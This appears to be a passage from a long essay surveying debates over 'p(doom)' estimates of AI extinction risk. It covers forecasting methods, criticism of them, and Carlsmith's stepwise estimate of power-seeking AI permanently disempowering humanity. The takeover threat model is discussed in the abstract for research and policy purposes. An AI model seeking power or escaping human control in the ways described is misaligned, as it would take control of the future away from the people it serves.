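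In the second model, society only has to know whether the risk is above or below the cutoff, which is one bit of information. An interviewer could ask whether the guest thinks the chance is more than one in twenty, which would avoid the false precision of an answer like 3.38%. The advantage of a percentage is that listeners can compare it with whatever cutoff they accept. This hardly matters for Tegmark's 90%, which is above every cutoff in the table. But 25% would be acceptable to someone who shares Jones's assumptions, sets γ at 2 and expects AI to double life expectancy, and about five times too high for someone who expects only faster growth.

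## The case that the numbers are too weak to guide policy

A government can compare an estimate with a cutoff only if it has some reason to trust the estimate. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that no estimate of extinction from AI is reliable enough for governments to act on. They don't mind people forecasting the risk as an academic exercise, and they accept that companies may find the numbers useful. They also don't object in principle to giving a probability for an event that can happen only once.

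Narayanan and Kapoor write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years, anyone would ask for their evidence. They think people forget to ask for evidence about AI because most probabilities come from a sound method, so a percentage seems more trustworthy than a worry put into words. A forecaster might persuade a skeptic by pointing to past cases, reasoning from a theory, or asking the skeptic to trust the forecaster's judgment, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these works for human extinction from AI.

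### Past cases

An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Those drivers are the reference class, the past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one. The insurer could use drivers in the same city, or narrow the class by age or type of car. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate.

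With political events, the choice of comparison matters more. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, points out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015 but also belonged to several wider classes, such as failed negotiations and forced currency conversions. Tetlock thinks past cases still help with such events. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human extinction caused by AI is far more unusual. People have compared it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these comparisons helps much in judging whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it, the source of most of the uncertainty.

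Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, answered them in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024). She agrees that many of the gravest risks have no clear reference class, but she doesn't see that as a reason to stop estimating them. Her best example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. On 15 December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34%, while *Foreign Policy* told readers that Russia probably wouldn't invade. The forecast reached 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine", and Russia invaded on 24 February.

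The forecasters did better than those commentators, but this is one success, which Hickman picked after the event. The question was also easier than one about AI catastrophe, because countries have invaded their neighbors many times and the forecasters learned within weeks whether they had been right.

### Why asteroids are different

Narayanan and Kapoor accept estimates of existential risk from asteroids. Nobody has observed an impact large enough to end civilization, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones. They can calculate how the frequency of impacts falls as the energy rises, then extend that relationship to larger impacts. They use data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics to work out how big an impact would darken the skies long enough to destroy global agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor think this method works only because an asteroid strike is a purely physical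 event.

A pseudonymous blogger, titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, tries a similar extrapolation with terrorism. Researchers catalogued more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found that the deaths followed a power law, in which each tenfold rise in the death toll reduces the probability by the same factor:

P(at least x deaths) ∝ x^(−a)

Extending this line to the whole human race gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. Titotal advises against taking the result very seriously. The trend held over three tenfold steps in the number of deaths, and the extrapolation adds seven more. The exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period. Over seven tenfold steps, that difference changes the answer by a factor of 10^(1.5 × 7), or about 30 billion.

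AI has caused far fewer recorded deaths than terrorism, so there is no good trend to extend. Any such trend would describe today's systems, whereas people fear future ones. Titotal adds that the asteroid estimate is less complete than it looks, because nobody has data on whether humanity would manage to deflect a large asteroid.

The nearest equivalent for AI is a dashboard that opened in September 2026, on which four leading AI models forecast both catastrophes and smaller harms (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). The economist Tim Harford points out in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) that people can observe the smaller losses, which might tell them something about the larger ones. In time the dashboard should show how well the models forecast smaller harms. Unlike the asteroid method, though, it has no tested law connecting small harms to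 large ones. The models' estimates of the probability that an AI catastrophe will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 are still judgments, ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%.

A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noticed another difference between asteroid risk and AI risk. Scientists can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact if nobody intervenes, and a government can then ask how much a deflection program would reduce it. But AI exists only because people build it, so if nobody does anything, there is no risk. Forecasters could instead imagine companies making AI more capable without making it safer, but companies already work on control because customers want products that do what they ask.

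Probabilities can be of some use here, despite the reader's conclusion that they are useless. A forecaster can give one probability with a policy in place and another without it. But to judge the policy, a government needs the difference between the two, and nobody can check either number. The 0.1% in Gowers's example was an assumed figure of this kind.

### Theory

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate pure deduction with a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes says his chance of catching a suspect is exactly two-thirds. He can be that precise because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel inside one of them, and he can predict everything else the man will do.

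Nobody understands the future of AI very well. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain, and they also have to assume how much the brain uses. Even if both assumptions are right, they don't help estimate the chance of losing control of AI.

Splitting the risk into steps, as Growiec and Prettner do with their four probabilities, can make an estimate look more like the output of a theory. As a warning, titotal cites the 2% chance that the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump in 2015 of winning the Republican nomination. Silver imagined six stages with a 50% chance of surviving each, and 0.5⁶ is 1.6%. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later acknowledged that his estimate was far too low. Titotal thinks the most likely mistake was ignoring how success at one stage affects the next. If surviving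 the first three stages had raised Trump's chance at each of the others to 90%, the estimate would have been 9%.

A model might also be wrong altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model can't be used to calculate the probability of its own failure, so a careful forecaster has to guess it. The forecaster could count how often similar models have failed, but would first have to decide which models are similar enough to include.

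### Judgment

That leaves subjective probability, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that forecasters still have to base their judgment on past cases or theory, and merely avoid explaining how. They note that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differ by orders of magnitude, even among people who have studied the question for months.

How the question is asked can matter just as much. Titotal cites a survey in which college graduates gave a median 2% chance of AI causing extinction by 2100. Researchers then gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to fill in "1 in X". The median was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. These were members of the public, and experts' answers might shift less, but at least one of the two medians must be very wrong.

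Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record on other questions does not make up for a missing explanation. If a brilliant election forecaster announced an alien landing, they say, nobody should believe it on the strength of the elections. They also argue that a track record cannot reveal a habit of overestimating very rare events. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how this skill declines on less traditional ones.

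Averaging many guesses doesn't remove a bias that the forecasters share. Some people who like forecasting also distrust the existing averages. Dickens (2025) writes in *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?* that on most questions about the future, he more or less believes whatever the crowd on a forecasting site predicts. He would like to do the same for existential risks, but none of the combined forecasts look reliable to him.

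Hickman defends judgment by arguing that numbers show how people would change their minds. She imagines one person who puts the risk at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80% chance, moves only to 10.2%.

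Hickman calls the first person's change tenfold, but it is a thousandfold, and it doesn't fit her other figures. Someone who gives the attack a 1% chance, and would put doom at one in a thousand if it happened, must already put doom at no less than 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. The error helps her case, because readers couldn't have caught it if she had described the person as moving from "extremely unlikely" to "very unlikely" instead of using numbers. Probabilities can show that someone's beliefs are inconsistent even when nobody can test whether those beliefs are true.

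### What a government has to explain

Narayanan and Kapoor think that a government acting on a probability must be able to explain that probability to the public, because people have to obey a law even if they doubt the forecast behind it, and that the explanation has to come from the forecaster. They appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The need for an explanation is greatest when a policy's burdens are heavy and fall unevenly. If a government banned companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify, it would have to tell the people who benefit from those models why they should give them up.

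They also worry about officials multiplying these probabilities by the number of lives at stake. A 1% chance of killing 8.3 billion people comes to 83 million expected deaths, which could justify drastic measures, including a halt to AI development. An estimate of 0.01% would fall below Growiec and Prettner's 0.28% cutoff, while 1% is above it, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody has the evidence to choose between the two estimates.

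The strongest part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case doesn't require every forecast to be worthless. Even if 10% is somebody's honest and careful judgment, an official can defend it to a person who says 0.01% only by giving the reasons behind it, and the percentage then adds little. Narayanan and Kapoor strongly disagree with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, but they praise it for expressing its signers' fear without a number.

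The argument is less decisive about who bears the burden of justification. It places that burden on people who want restrictions, because restrictions limit freedom. Max Tegmark would place it on AI companies, because they expose everyone else to a possible danger. A better estimate of the risk wouldn't settle that disagreement.

### Are the numbers too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most published estimates are inflated. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and their colleagues then reinforce the belief. Among safety researchers, they write, claiming a high p(doom) seems to have become a way to signal commitment to the cause. Forecasters overlap with effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can and often worry about AI. Little evidence emerges that could change anyone's mind, so people may keep the estimate they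 arrived with. Tim Tyler had made a similar point about self-selection in 2010.

Titotal describes another source of high numbers. In the example, a man called Ed estimates the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a huge eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows almost nothing about supervolcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower. Knowing little about an event is no reason to think it has a 5% chance of happening.

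These suspicions are reasonable, but they don't establish how large the bias is. People who find the arguments for AI risk convincing will tend to join the field whether or not the arguments are right. Titotal also lists biases that would make estimates too low, such as expecting the future to resemble the present and wanting to avoid upsetting information. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that forecasters might underestimate the risk. They find the reasons less persuasive and set them aside, because they think those who want restrictions must justify their numbers. That argument about the burden of proof doesn't show that the estimates are too high.

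They add that anyone who does use the estimates should prefer those of trained forecasters to those of AI experts. Later evidence makes this advice look doubtful. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. These errors were about AI progress, not extinction, but progress is a subject on which Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasting can be useful.

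### What the public hears

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Several critics objected to the number itself, including Amanda Shendruk, who writes a newsletter about data and called it "a hunch with a percent sign". Forecasters base the chance of rain on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash come from a century of aviation data. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) writes that AI extinction has no such baseline. With no method to rely on, readers have to trust the person who gives the number.

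In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026), the software engineer Jake Gold argues that people who see "10%" next to Hubinger's job title will assume it is an expert estimate, even though Hubinger presented it as his own opinion. Epidemiologists in the Covid pandemic could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology, but no field has a record of predicting AI extinction. Gold is happy for researchers to warn people and explain how things could go wrong, as long as they leave out the number.

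Gold also points out that Hubinger graduated from college only in 2019. This objection is weaker, since Geoffrey Hinton has decades of experience and gives a similar figure, which he admits is a guess. Evidently, more experience doesn't give researchers a method for estimating the risk.

Gold's main point has won some agreement even on LessWrong. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, compares the researcher to a financial adviser who tells a client that a portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust, then admits that this was a guess. The client would be angry even if the guess was sincere. Valentine suggests that researchers could explain that there are no good models before giving a number, but expects journalists to quote the number alone. Researchers could instead say "small but serious", which leaves out the estimate,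 or cite a survey of their colleagues, although Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore such surveys.

Even people who know that a figure is a guess can misread it. Wright (2026), in *'P(doom)' Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, notes that Hubinger had earlier put the chance of existential risk from AI at around 80%. That is compatible with his later figure of "greater than 10%", which covers only the death of everyone within ten years and sets no upper limit, so the lower number doesn't show that he has become much less worried. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's ten-year deadline correctly but then gives it as 2030, about six years too early.

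People also disagree about what counts as a high number. Lina Khan called herself an optimist at 15%, which bewildered experts, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower, roughly 0.015%, before using that word, so they evidently have a rough scale of their own.

Harford asks what people are trying to achieve with these predictions. Some are making small talk, like the guests who compared numbers at Levin's house party. Others want attention or a reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, applied Newton's ideas to the economy with little success, but he advertised heavily whenever he was right. Harford also retells the story of an astrologer whom Louis XI of France planned to execute. Asked to predict his own death, the astrologer said it would come three days before the king's, which saved his life.

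A forecaster with a bad motive can still be right, so these stories don't show that any p(doom) is wrong. Harford's example from the computer industry is more relevant to policy. Planners at a mainframe maker had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, but hadn't thought seriously about what kind of machines would supply it. Even a perfect forecast of demand could have left them unprepared for laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that knew p(doom) was exactly 10% would still not know whether the main danger was a company losing control of its own model or a terrorist using one to make a virus, and it would need different laws for each.

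### Acting without an estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor also advise governments against restricting AI development, saying that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. Hickman asks how much they would increase it. Another reader of the essay asked whether uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would make it worse.

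The two authors set out their own view of AI a year later in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society but are nothing like a separate species. The comparison may be right, and they don't derive a probability from it. But a skeptic could ask them to justify their choice of past cases, just as they ask forecasters to.

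Instead of restrictions, they recommend policies that would help if the risk is high and still do more good than harm if it is negligible. People who disagree about p(doom) could all support such policies, so the policies are easier to justify to the public.

Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would cut the risk of a $5 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. If p is the probability of the catastrophe without the measure, the expected benefit is p × 0.1 × $5 trillion, so the measure is worth paying for if p is above 0.2%. At 10%, the benefit is 50 times the cost. The measure would fail Narayanan and Kapoor's test whatever the risk, because it does no good if the risk is negligible. Their test is meant to work without an estimate, but here it gives the same answer as assuming the risk is close to zero.

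Governments therefore have to take some view of how large the risk is, even if they can't defend an exact figure. Hickman thinks the exact distribution of p(doom) estimates matters less than identifying the events that would come before a catastrophe. She thinks policymakers should decide how much risk is unacceptable and say in advance what would change their minds, such as China seizing control of chip manufacturing in Taiwan.

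## Why some AI safety researchers want to drop the question

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates of AI risk are too high. Several people who think the danger is grave also dislike p(doom), because they think the question gets in the way of dealing with the danger. Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, declined to give an interviewer his number. According to *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he said he wasn't particularly confident in his answer, and that the habit of asking for off-the-cuff numbers makes them seem more important than they are.

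Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is near the top of PauseAI's list, has five objections to p(doom). He thinks the number should depend on what people do about AI, and that people with the same number can have very different pictures of how AI will develop. He also thinks that forcing an intuition into a number can distort the intuition, that most people lack the training to do it well, and that people now use the number as a marker of identity. Isaac King had made some of the same complaints in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, posted on 1 January 2024. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher who detests the term, called it a dumb meme in a 2026 LessWrong post.

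### What a number leaves out

King points out that p(doom) can mean the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, within two centuries, or soon after somebody builds superintelligence. These probabilities depend on different things. A person may give a low ten-year figure only because they doubt that today's language models can lead to human-level AI. Someone who gives a low figure for the period after superintelligence arrives probably expects it to be fairly easy to control.

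Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *Stop talking about p(doom)*, imagines two people, Alice and Bob, who both expect AI to take control of the future without killing everyone. Alice counts that as doom and says 90%. Bob doesn't, so he says 5% and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that Bob expects humanity to stay in charge, but he thinks humanity is 95% likely to lose control and is willing to accept that. They make nearly the same forecast but disagree about whether the outcome would be acceptable. Someone who saw only their numbers would think they agreed about what is acceptable and disagreed about the forecast.

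Equal numbers can mislead people too. A commenter on Yudkowsky's thread compares p(doom) to an average. Suppose two people each have a list of numbers and tell each other only the average, which is seven in both cases. Before they spoke, they knew that they had no information about each other's lists. Now they may think the lists are the same, even if one is 6, 7 and 8 and the other is 1, 1 and 19.

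Harms accepts that "I'm worried about AI" is vague too, but he doesn't mind vagueness that everyone can see. A listener knows to ask what "I'm worried" means, but may think they already know what "40%" means. Defining doom along with the number solves this in conversation, but works less well in print, where the definition often gets lost.

### Turning an intuition into a percentage

Yudkowsky describes p(doom) figures as rough log-odds. The log-odds of an event are the logarithm of its odds, so every tenfold increase in the odds adds the same amount. Going from 50% to about 91% raises the odds tenfold, from 1:1 to 10:1. Going from 99% to about 99.9% also raises them about tenfold, although the percentage hardly changes. Yudkowsky thinks people may do violence to their own minds by forcing their intuitions into these terms, and says he doesn't do it himself. A comment in *Yudkowsky on "Don't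 use p(doom)"* quotes similar advice from 2008, when he wrote that "numbers should come from numbers" and advised against inventing probabilities by methods that don't involve numbers.

One commenter had often seen Yudkowsky make this claim but had never seen a longer defense of it. This commenter thinks numbers do more good than harm, because they are clear and people can check whether several of them are consistent, as in Hickman's example of the power grid. Another commenter avoids numbers in LessWrong posts because about half the discussion would then be about the number, but sometimes works out a probability in private to clarify their thinking, and then pays little attention to the result. The effect on discussion is a good reason to keep numbers out of some essays, but it doesn't show that estimating them harms anyone's thinking.

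Yudkowsky's point about training has better support. He says most people lack the basic practice with calibration and prediction markets (where people bet on future events) that they would need to give a meaningful figure. In the survey that titotal cites, the median answer fell by a factor of 600,000 when researchers changed how they asked the question. People whose answers change that much don't have a settled probability to report.

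Harms also worries about people adjusting their numbers after hearing other people's. Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 1,000 beans. An expert who was about to write 5,000 sees that guess and writes 3,000 instead. The expert may well have improved their own guess, but anyone who now averages the two counts the first guess twice and gets 2,000, whereas the two independent guesses would have averaged 3,000.

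Harms gives two estimates. The first is 100%, in the sense that he fails whenever he tries to tell a concrete story in which superintelligence goes well without some mysterious breakthrough. He wants people to use that figure if they are averaging independent opinions. The second allows for his own ignorance and is a lot lower. One reader objected that allowing for ignorance doesn't have to mean copying other people. It can also mean looking at history, such as what happened when modern humans met Neanderthals. Harms agreed that he had been a bit sloppy about this.

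He would rather people exchanged evidence than conclusions. He imagines a man called Gloomer, a pessimist by temperament, who starts with odds of 99:1 that humanity will go extinct in his lifetime. Gloomer then learns of a promising safety technique, and his odds fall to 9:1. This is good news, because it cuts his odds of doom by a factor of 11. But if someone asks for his p(doom), he says 90%, which sounds like bad news.

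A listener who starts at 50% would go up to 70% if she averaged her number with Gloomer's. If she instead asked what he had learned, hadn't heard it before and found it as convincing as he did, her odds would go from 1:1 to 1:11, and her p(doom) would fall to about 8%.

### A badge of identity

Yudkowsky says people use the number as "some sort of weird astrological sign", and that this makes it harder to think about the underlying facts without social pressure. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, describes a workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area where the icebreaker was to give your name and your p(doom), so people had to state a position before they had discussed anything.

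King thinks giving a high p(doom) has become a way to show that you belong to the group that worries about AI. He recalls a Twitter joke that people whose p(doom) is too low could be turned away from the effective altruists' "cuddle pile". He worries that this signaling makes it easy for outsiders to treat "doomers" as a single group, and to dismiss all of them when one makes a bad argument. A commenter on Yudkowsky's thread sees the same habit on both sides, where people openly recommend ignoring anyone whose number is too high or too low.

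King also thinks quoting the numbers is a poor way to persuade people. In his experience, people who want to speed up AI say the figures are made up, and explaining probability theory to them doesn't change their minds. Most people find both explicit probabilities and the idea of AI killing everyone odd, so he expects them to reject the two together. He notes that people warned about climate change, nuclear war and asteroids without focusing on specific probabilities. He suggests telling a general audience that AI is risky and that companies are gambling with people's lives. Anyone who wants to make probabilities more familiar could start with something harmless, such as a 60% chance of going to a party tonight.

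One commenter replied that if AI is called risky, people can answer that all technologies are risky and humans are still alive, which is hard to counter without probabilities. King agreed that probabilities are useful once the other side has raised the issue. The commenter also thought that believing AI might well kill everyone identifies someone as part of the group much more strongly than using the term "p(doom)", and is much easier to mock. If so, dropping the term would not protect anyone from ridicule. King thinks people react more to familiar phrases than to ideas, but he calls his whole post "complete speculation" based partly on arguments on Twitter.

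Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, has defended the term to Harms, arguing that it is catchy and gets people to think about a danger they would otherwise ignore. Harms concedes that it probably does, but he thinks other ideas have also spread well and lead to better conversations. One example is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop.

### Forecasting something people can change

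Yudkowsky wants people to say how likely doom is if they take a particular action. One person on LessWrong put the chance that any human will be alive in a hundred years at 7%, but at 98% if all AI research magically stopped now or MIRI somehow gained control of it. That makes the chance that everyone will be dead 93% overall and 2% with the intervention. These estimates are consistent if the person thinks such an effective intervention has no more than about a 7% chance of happening (0.07 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.071). Someone who heard only "93%" wouldn't know how much this person thinks survival depends on what people do.

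The physicist Michael Nielsen had already made a similar objection in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), calling the concept of p(doom) badly misleading because the outcome depends on choices people can still make. One reader replied that people sensibly ask whether their country will win a war, or whether a new virus will overwhelm their hospitals, although both depend heavily on human choices.

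Harms accepts that people can forecast such things, but he objects that forecasting puts the speaker in the role of a spectator. He asks readers how likely they are to say "Zimbabwe" out loud in the next minute. An observer could reasonably estimate a probability, but the readers only have to decide whether they want to say it.

Sharing a forecast can also change the outcome. If Harms told his wife they had an 8% chance of divorcing within five years, she might take it as a lack of commitment and answer with 14%, which would worry him. He thinks something similar happens when the head of an AI company says rivals won't slow down. The rivals take this to mean that the company doesn't intend to slow down either, which gives them a reason to keep going.

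A low number can backfire too. Harms has met people whose p(doom) is low because they assume humanity will see the danger and slow down in time. Others may take the low number as a reason not to bother, even though the people who gave it think slowing down is essential.

The main rebuttal is that one person hardly affects the outcome. One commenter believes their best and worst future choices would change the probability of doom by less than 0.01 percentage points. Their forecast already accounts for what they are likely to do, and they see no reason to withhold it. When another reader made the fatalism argument in person, he was asked whether he thought he could shift the risk by more than a couple of percent, and he admitted that this was a pretty good reply.

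It is a good reply for most people, but not for those whose own decisions could change the odds. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the work on *AI 2027*, has reportedly said that replacing the chief executive of a particular AI company could change his p(doom) by at least ten percentage points. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, so his estimate of 25% is partly a forecast of what he himself will do.

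People with little individual influence can matter as a group. If each of 1,000 people can lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points, and their efforts add up, together they can lower it by ten points. It is harder to explain why any one of them should take all ten points into account. Under causal decision theory, people should consider only what their own act will cause. Yudkowsky helped to develop functional decision theory, under which people should treat their choice as the result of a way of reasoning that others may share. If 1,000 people reason the same way about whether to act, they will all reach the same answer, so each should compare a world where they all act with one where none do.

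The strength of this argument depends on how many people reason alike. One commenter suspects that the link between two people's choices weakens very quickly as their thinking diverges. Another replies that people who learned to think from similar sources, and who talk to each other, should have quite closely linked choices. The argument therefore seems stronger for colleagues who have read the same essays than for humanity as a whole.

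Even if the argument is right, it is about how to choose, and people don't have to change their forecasts because of it. Another reader compares the situation to a high school football team playing top professionals. The captain should look for any strategy that might win, but would be foolish to expect a win. Harms himself seems to look for a way to win without expecting to. In Doom Debates' *AI Corrigibility Debate*, from November 2025, he says that he isn't optimistic but also isn't a "doomer", because he believes people can overcome the challenges they face.

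Not everyone distinguishes between the two. One reader of his post reasoned that if doom is fairly likely and only a few people can affect it, almost nobody should care whether AI kills everyone, and called this view "freeing". This is the reaction Harms fears, though one comment is little evidence of how common it is.

### What to ask instead

Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" that they think would prevent extinction, with "nothing" as an acceptable answer. This question makes people connect the danger to something a government or company could do.

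One commenter's answer included details that a percentage would have left out. If human-level AI requires models many times larger than today's, this person wants a permanent worldwide halt, enforced by a treaty between China and the United States. If somebody could build it by adapting existing models for less than $50 million, the commenter thinks perhaps no policy would be enough. Another commenter had once been stuck in an argument about the value of free speech. When he described the rules he wanted for social media, he and his opponent quickly agreed.

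Other commenters couldn't tell what Yudkowsky was asking. One wanted to know whose policy he meant, since it could be a United Nations treaty, a rule from US regulators or a plan followed by the leaders of the top AI companies. Yudkowsky also asked for a policy that is both necessary and sufficient, which may not exist, because if either of two policies would be enough alone, neither is necessary. Asking for a minimal sufficient policy would avoid this problem.

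It is harder to say how much remaining risk counts as prevention. One commenter asked whether the policy had to bring the chance of extinction down to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero. The original poster suggested a risk no higher than that of nuclear war. Someone else remembered Yudkowsky saying he would accept any solution that brought the chance of doom down to 50% or less, but couldn't find the source. The measures needed depend heavily on the target. Someone who puts the risk at 60% might need only modest measures to reach 50%, but a worldwide halt to reach 1%.

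One commenter found this objection unhelpful, arguing that when someone says a new hinge would fix a door, nobody asks for the probability that it will. Another pointed out that the future is much harder to predict than a door, and imagined asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France for the next 50 years. No policy could have guaranteed that, so the second commenter would instead have asked which policies best supported peace, and how.

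Yudkowsky's question works better as a follow-up to a probability estimate than as a replacement for one. In the debate between Tegmark and Ball, the discussion of policy had partly obscured the gap between their estimates.

Other substitutes still use numbers. The person who posted the thread prefers ranges to exact figures. A range avoids false precision, but people can give the same range for different reasons, or use it to show which group they belong to. People who compile estimates can also leave out a range's context, as Wikipedia's editors did with Shane Legg's answer.

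The same person also suggested separating the risk of building superintelligence soon with present techniques from the overall risk. This would let the people Harms has met who expect humanity to slow down give a high number for the first and a low one for the second. But a commenter objected that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques. The risk depends on whether the techniques in use at the time will be safe enough, and the first number could greatly overestimate it. The commenter also expected people to keep quoting that number as a forecast of what will happen.

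Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, has tried more careful questions. In 2021 he asked roughly 117 people working on long-term AI risk to estimate two probabilities: that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because of too little technical safety research, and that it would be drastically worse because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. In 2023 he made a much more detailed chart on which people could mark their views. The person who posted Yudkowsky's thread thinks the chart is too complicated for anything but an occasional survey, whereas people can easily tell each other a p(doom), even at a noisy party.

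## What forecasters offer in place of a single number

Forecasters and risk researchers have also looked for something more informative than a single number. Some split the estimate into steps. Others estimate the risk assuming a particular future, such as one with rapid AI progress, or ask about smaller disasters that people would live to observe.

### Splitting the risk into steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power for themselves would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He focused on systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or political strategy, and that make plans based on a good understanding of what they would gain from power over people. He set out six steps and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones had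 happened.

| Step | Probability, given the steps above | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
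| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. He thought he should probably add a percentage point or two, because AI could take power in ways that don't fit all six steps.

The table lets readers see which of Carlsmith's estimates they disagree with. Suppose one person doubles only the third figure, to 80%, because she thinks safe systems will be very hard to build. Her overall estimate rises to 10.3%. Another person agrees with Carlsmith about the difficulty but is certain that companies will be able to build advanced AI systems and will want to, which gives him an estimate of 9.9%. Both would say "about 10%", but she has more reason to fund technical research, while he has more reason to look for ways to weaken the incentives to build these systems.

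The steps also show how much Carlsmith's estimate should change as events unfold. If the first four came true, only the last two would remain, and his estimate would rise to 0.40 × 0.95, or 38%. He didn't put it higher because a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, far short of humanity losing control of its future, and he thought the world might still respond effectively.

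The usual objection is that anyone can make a conclusion look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Yudkowsky calls this the "Multiple Stage Fallacy", and Carlsmith takes the objection seriously. People may be reluctant to give even a nearly certain step a very high probability. If they never go above 90%, the combined probability can't exceed about 53% for six steps or 12% for twenty. They may also fail to properly imagine a world in which the earlier steps had happened, which was probably Nate Silver's mistake about Donald Trump's nomination.

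Carlsmith replies that some events do require many things to happen, and a forecaster who estimates the conclusion directly can overlook that. He also tried the argument with three steps instead of six and got 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20, again about 5%. This is a weak test, as he partly admits, because he already knew his six-step answer and was trying to keep his probabilities consistent. A better test would give the long version to one group of people and the short version to another.

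The estimate is also very sensitive to small changes. When Carlsmith put low and high figures into every step, the total ran from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he announced that his estimate had risen above 10%, but the note he added contains no new figures for the steps. Small changes to them could have doubled the total, such as raising the 40% steps to 46%, the 65% steps to 75% and the 80% step to 92%.

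Researchers are still working out how to build such models properly. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to set out an agenda of open questions.

### A separate estimate for each future

Carlsmith invites readers who expect faster or slower AI progress to replace his 65% with their own figure. Forecasters can also estimate how likely a catastrophe would be at a given pace of progress, so that they don't have to predict the pace itself. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, asked for such estimates in its ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results.

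LEAP counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than a tenth of the world's population (about 830 million people today) within five years. This definition includes disasters from which humanity would recover, but excludes a peaceful loss of control, which Carlsmith would count.

In the panel's slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe in each scenario. It also includes the figures for experts who made no assumption about progress, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in September.

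| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

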